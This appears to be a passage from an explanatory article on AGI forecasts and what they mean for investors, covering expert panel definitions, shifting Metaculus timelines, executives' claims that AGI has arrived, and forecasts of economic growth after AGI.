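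Some of the disagreement is about definitions. LEAP's definition is the only one in the table that explicitly limits cost, which matters a great deal to shareholders. An investor who agreed with LEAP's panel would have had no reason to buy shares when o3 solved puzzles at hundreds of times the cost of a person. But Todd's comparison suggests that such panels have underestimated how quickly capabilities would improve. If Hassabis's forecast is off by as much as company leaders' six-month promises were, AGI could take anywhere from two to nine years. Applying a rule about short promises to a much longer forecast is speculative, but the range shows how much uncertainty remains even for someone who trusts him.

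Metaculus forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. Shortly after the o3 announcement, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, even though models had kept improving. In 2026 it was November 2030, slightly later than it had been after o3, with an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036. Better models don't necessarily bring the expected date closer if forecasters had already assumed that models would improve.

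Some people think AGI is already here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither he nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". When he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Investors who sold Nvidia after Huang's announcement may also have thought that AGI had not been achieved.

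The economic effects could come much later than AGI. Metaculus forecasters expect world growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. Only 35 people answered, but even 11.6% is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues assumed for transformative AI. If AGI arrived in late 2030, growth would be 7.4% in about 2035 under this forecast. An investor could believe all of this but have no reason to pay much more for the S&P 500 on the day of a launch, because they expect most of the gains to go to other people or private companies.
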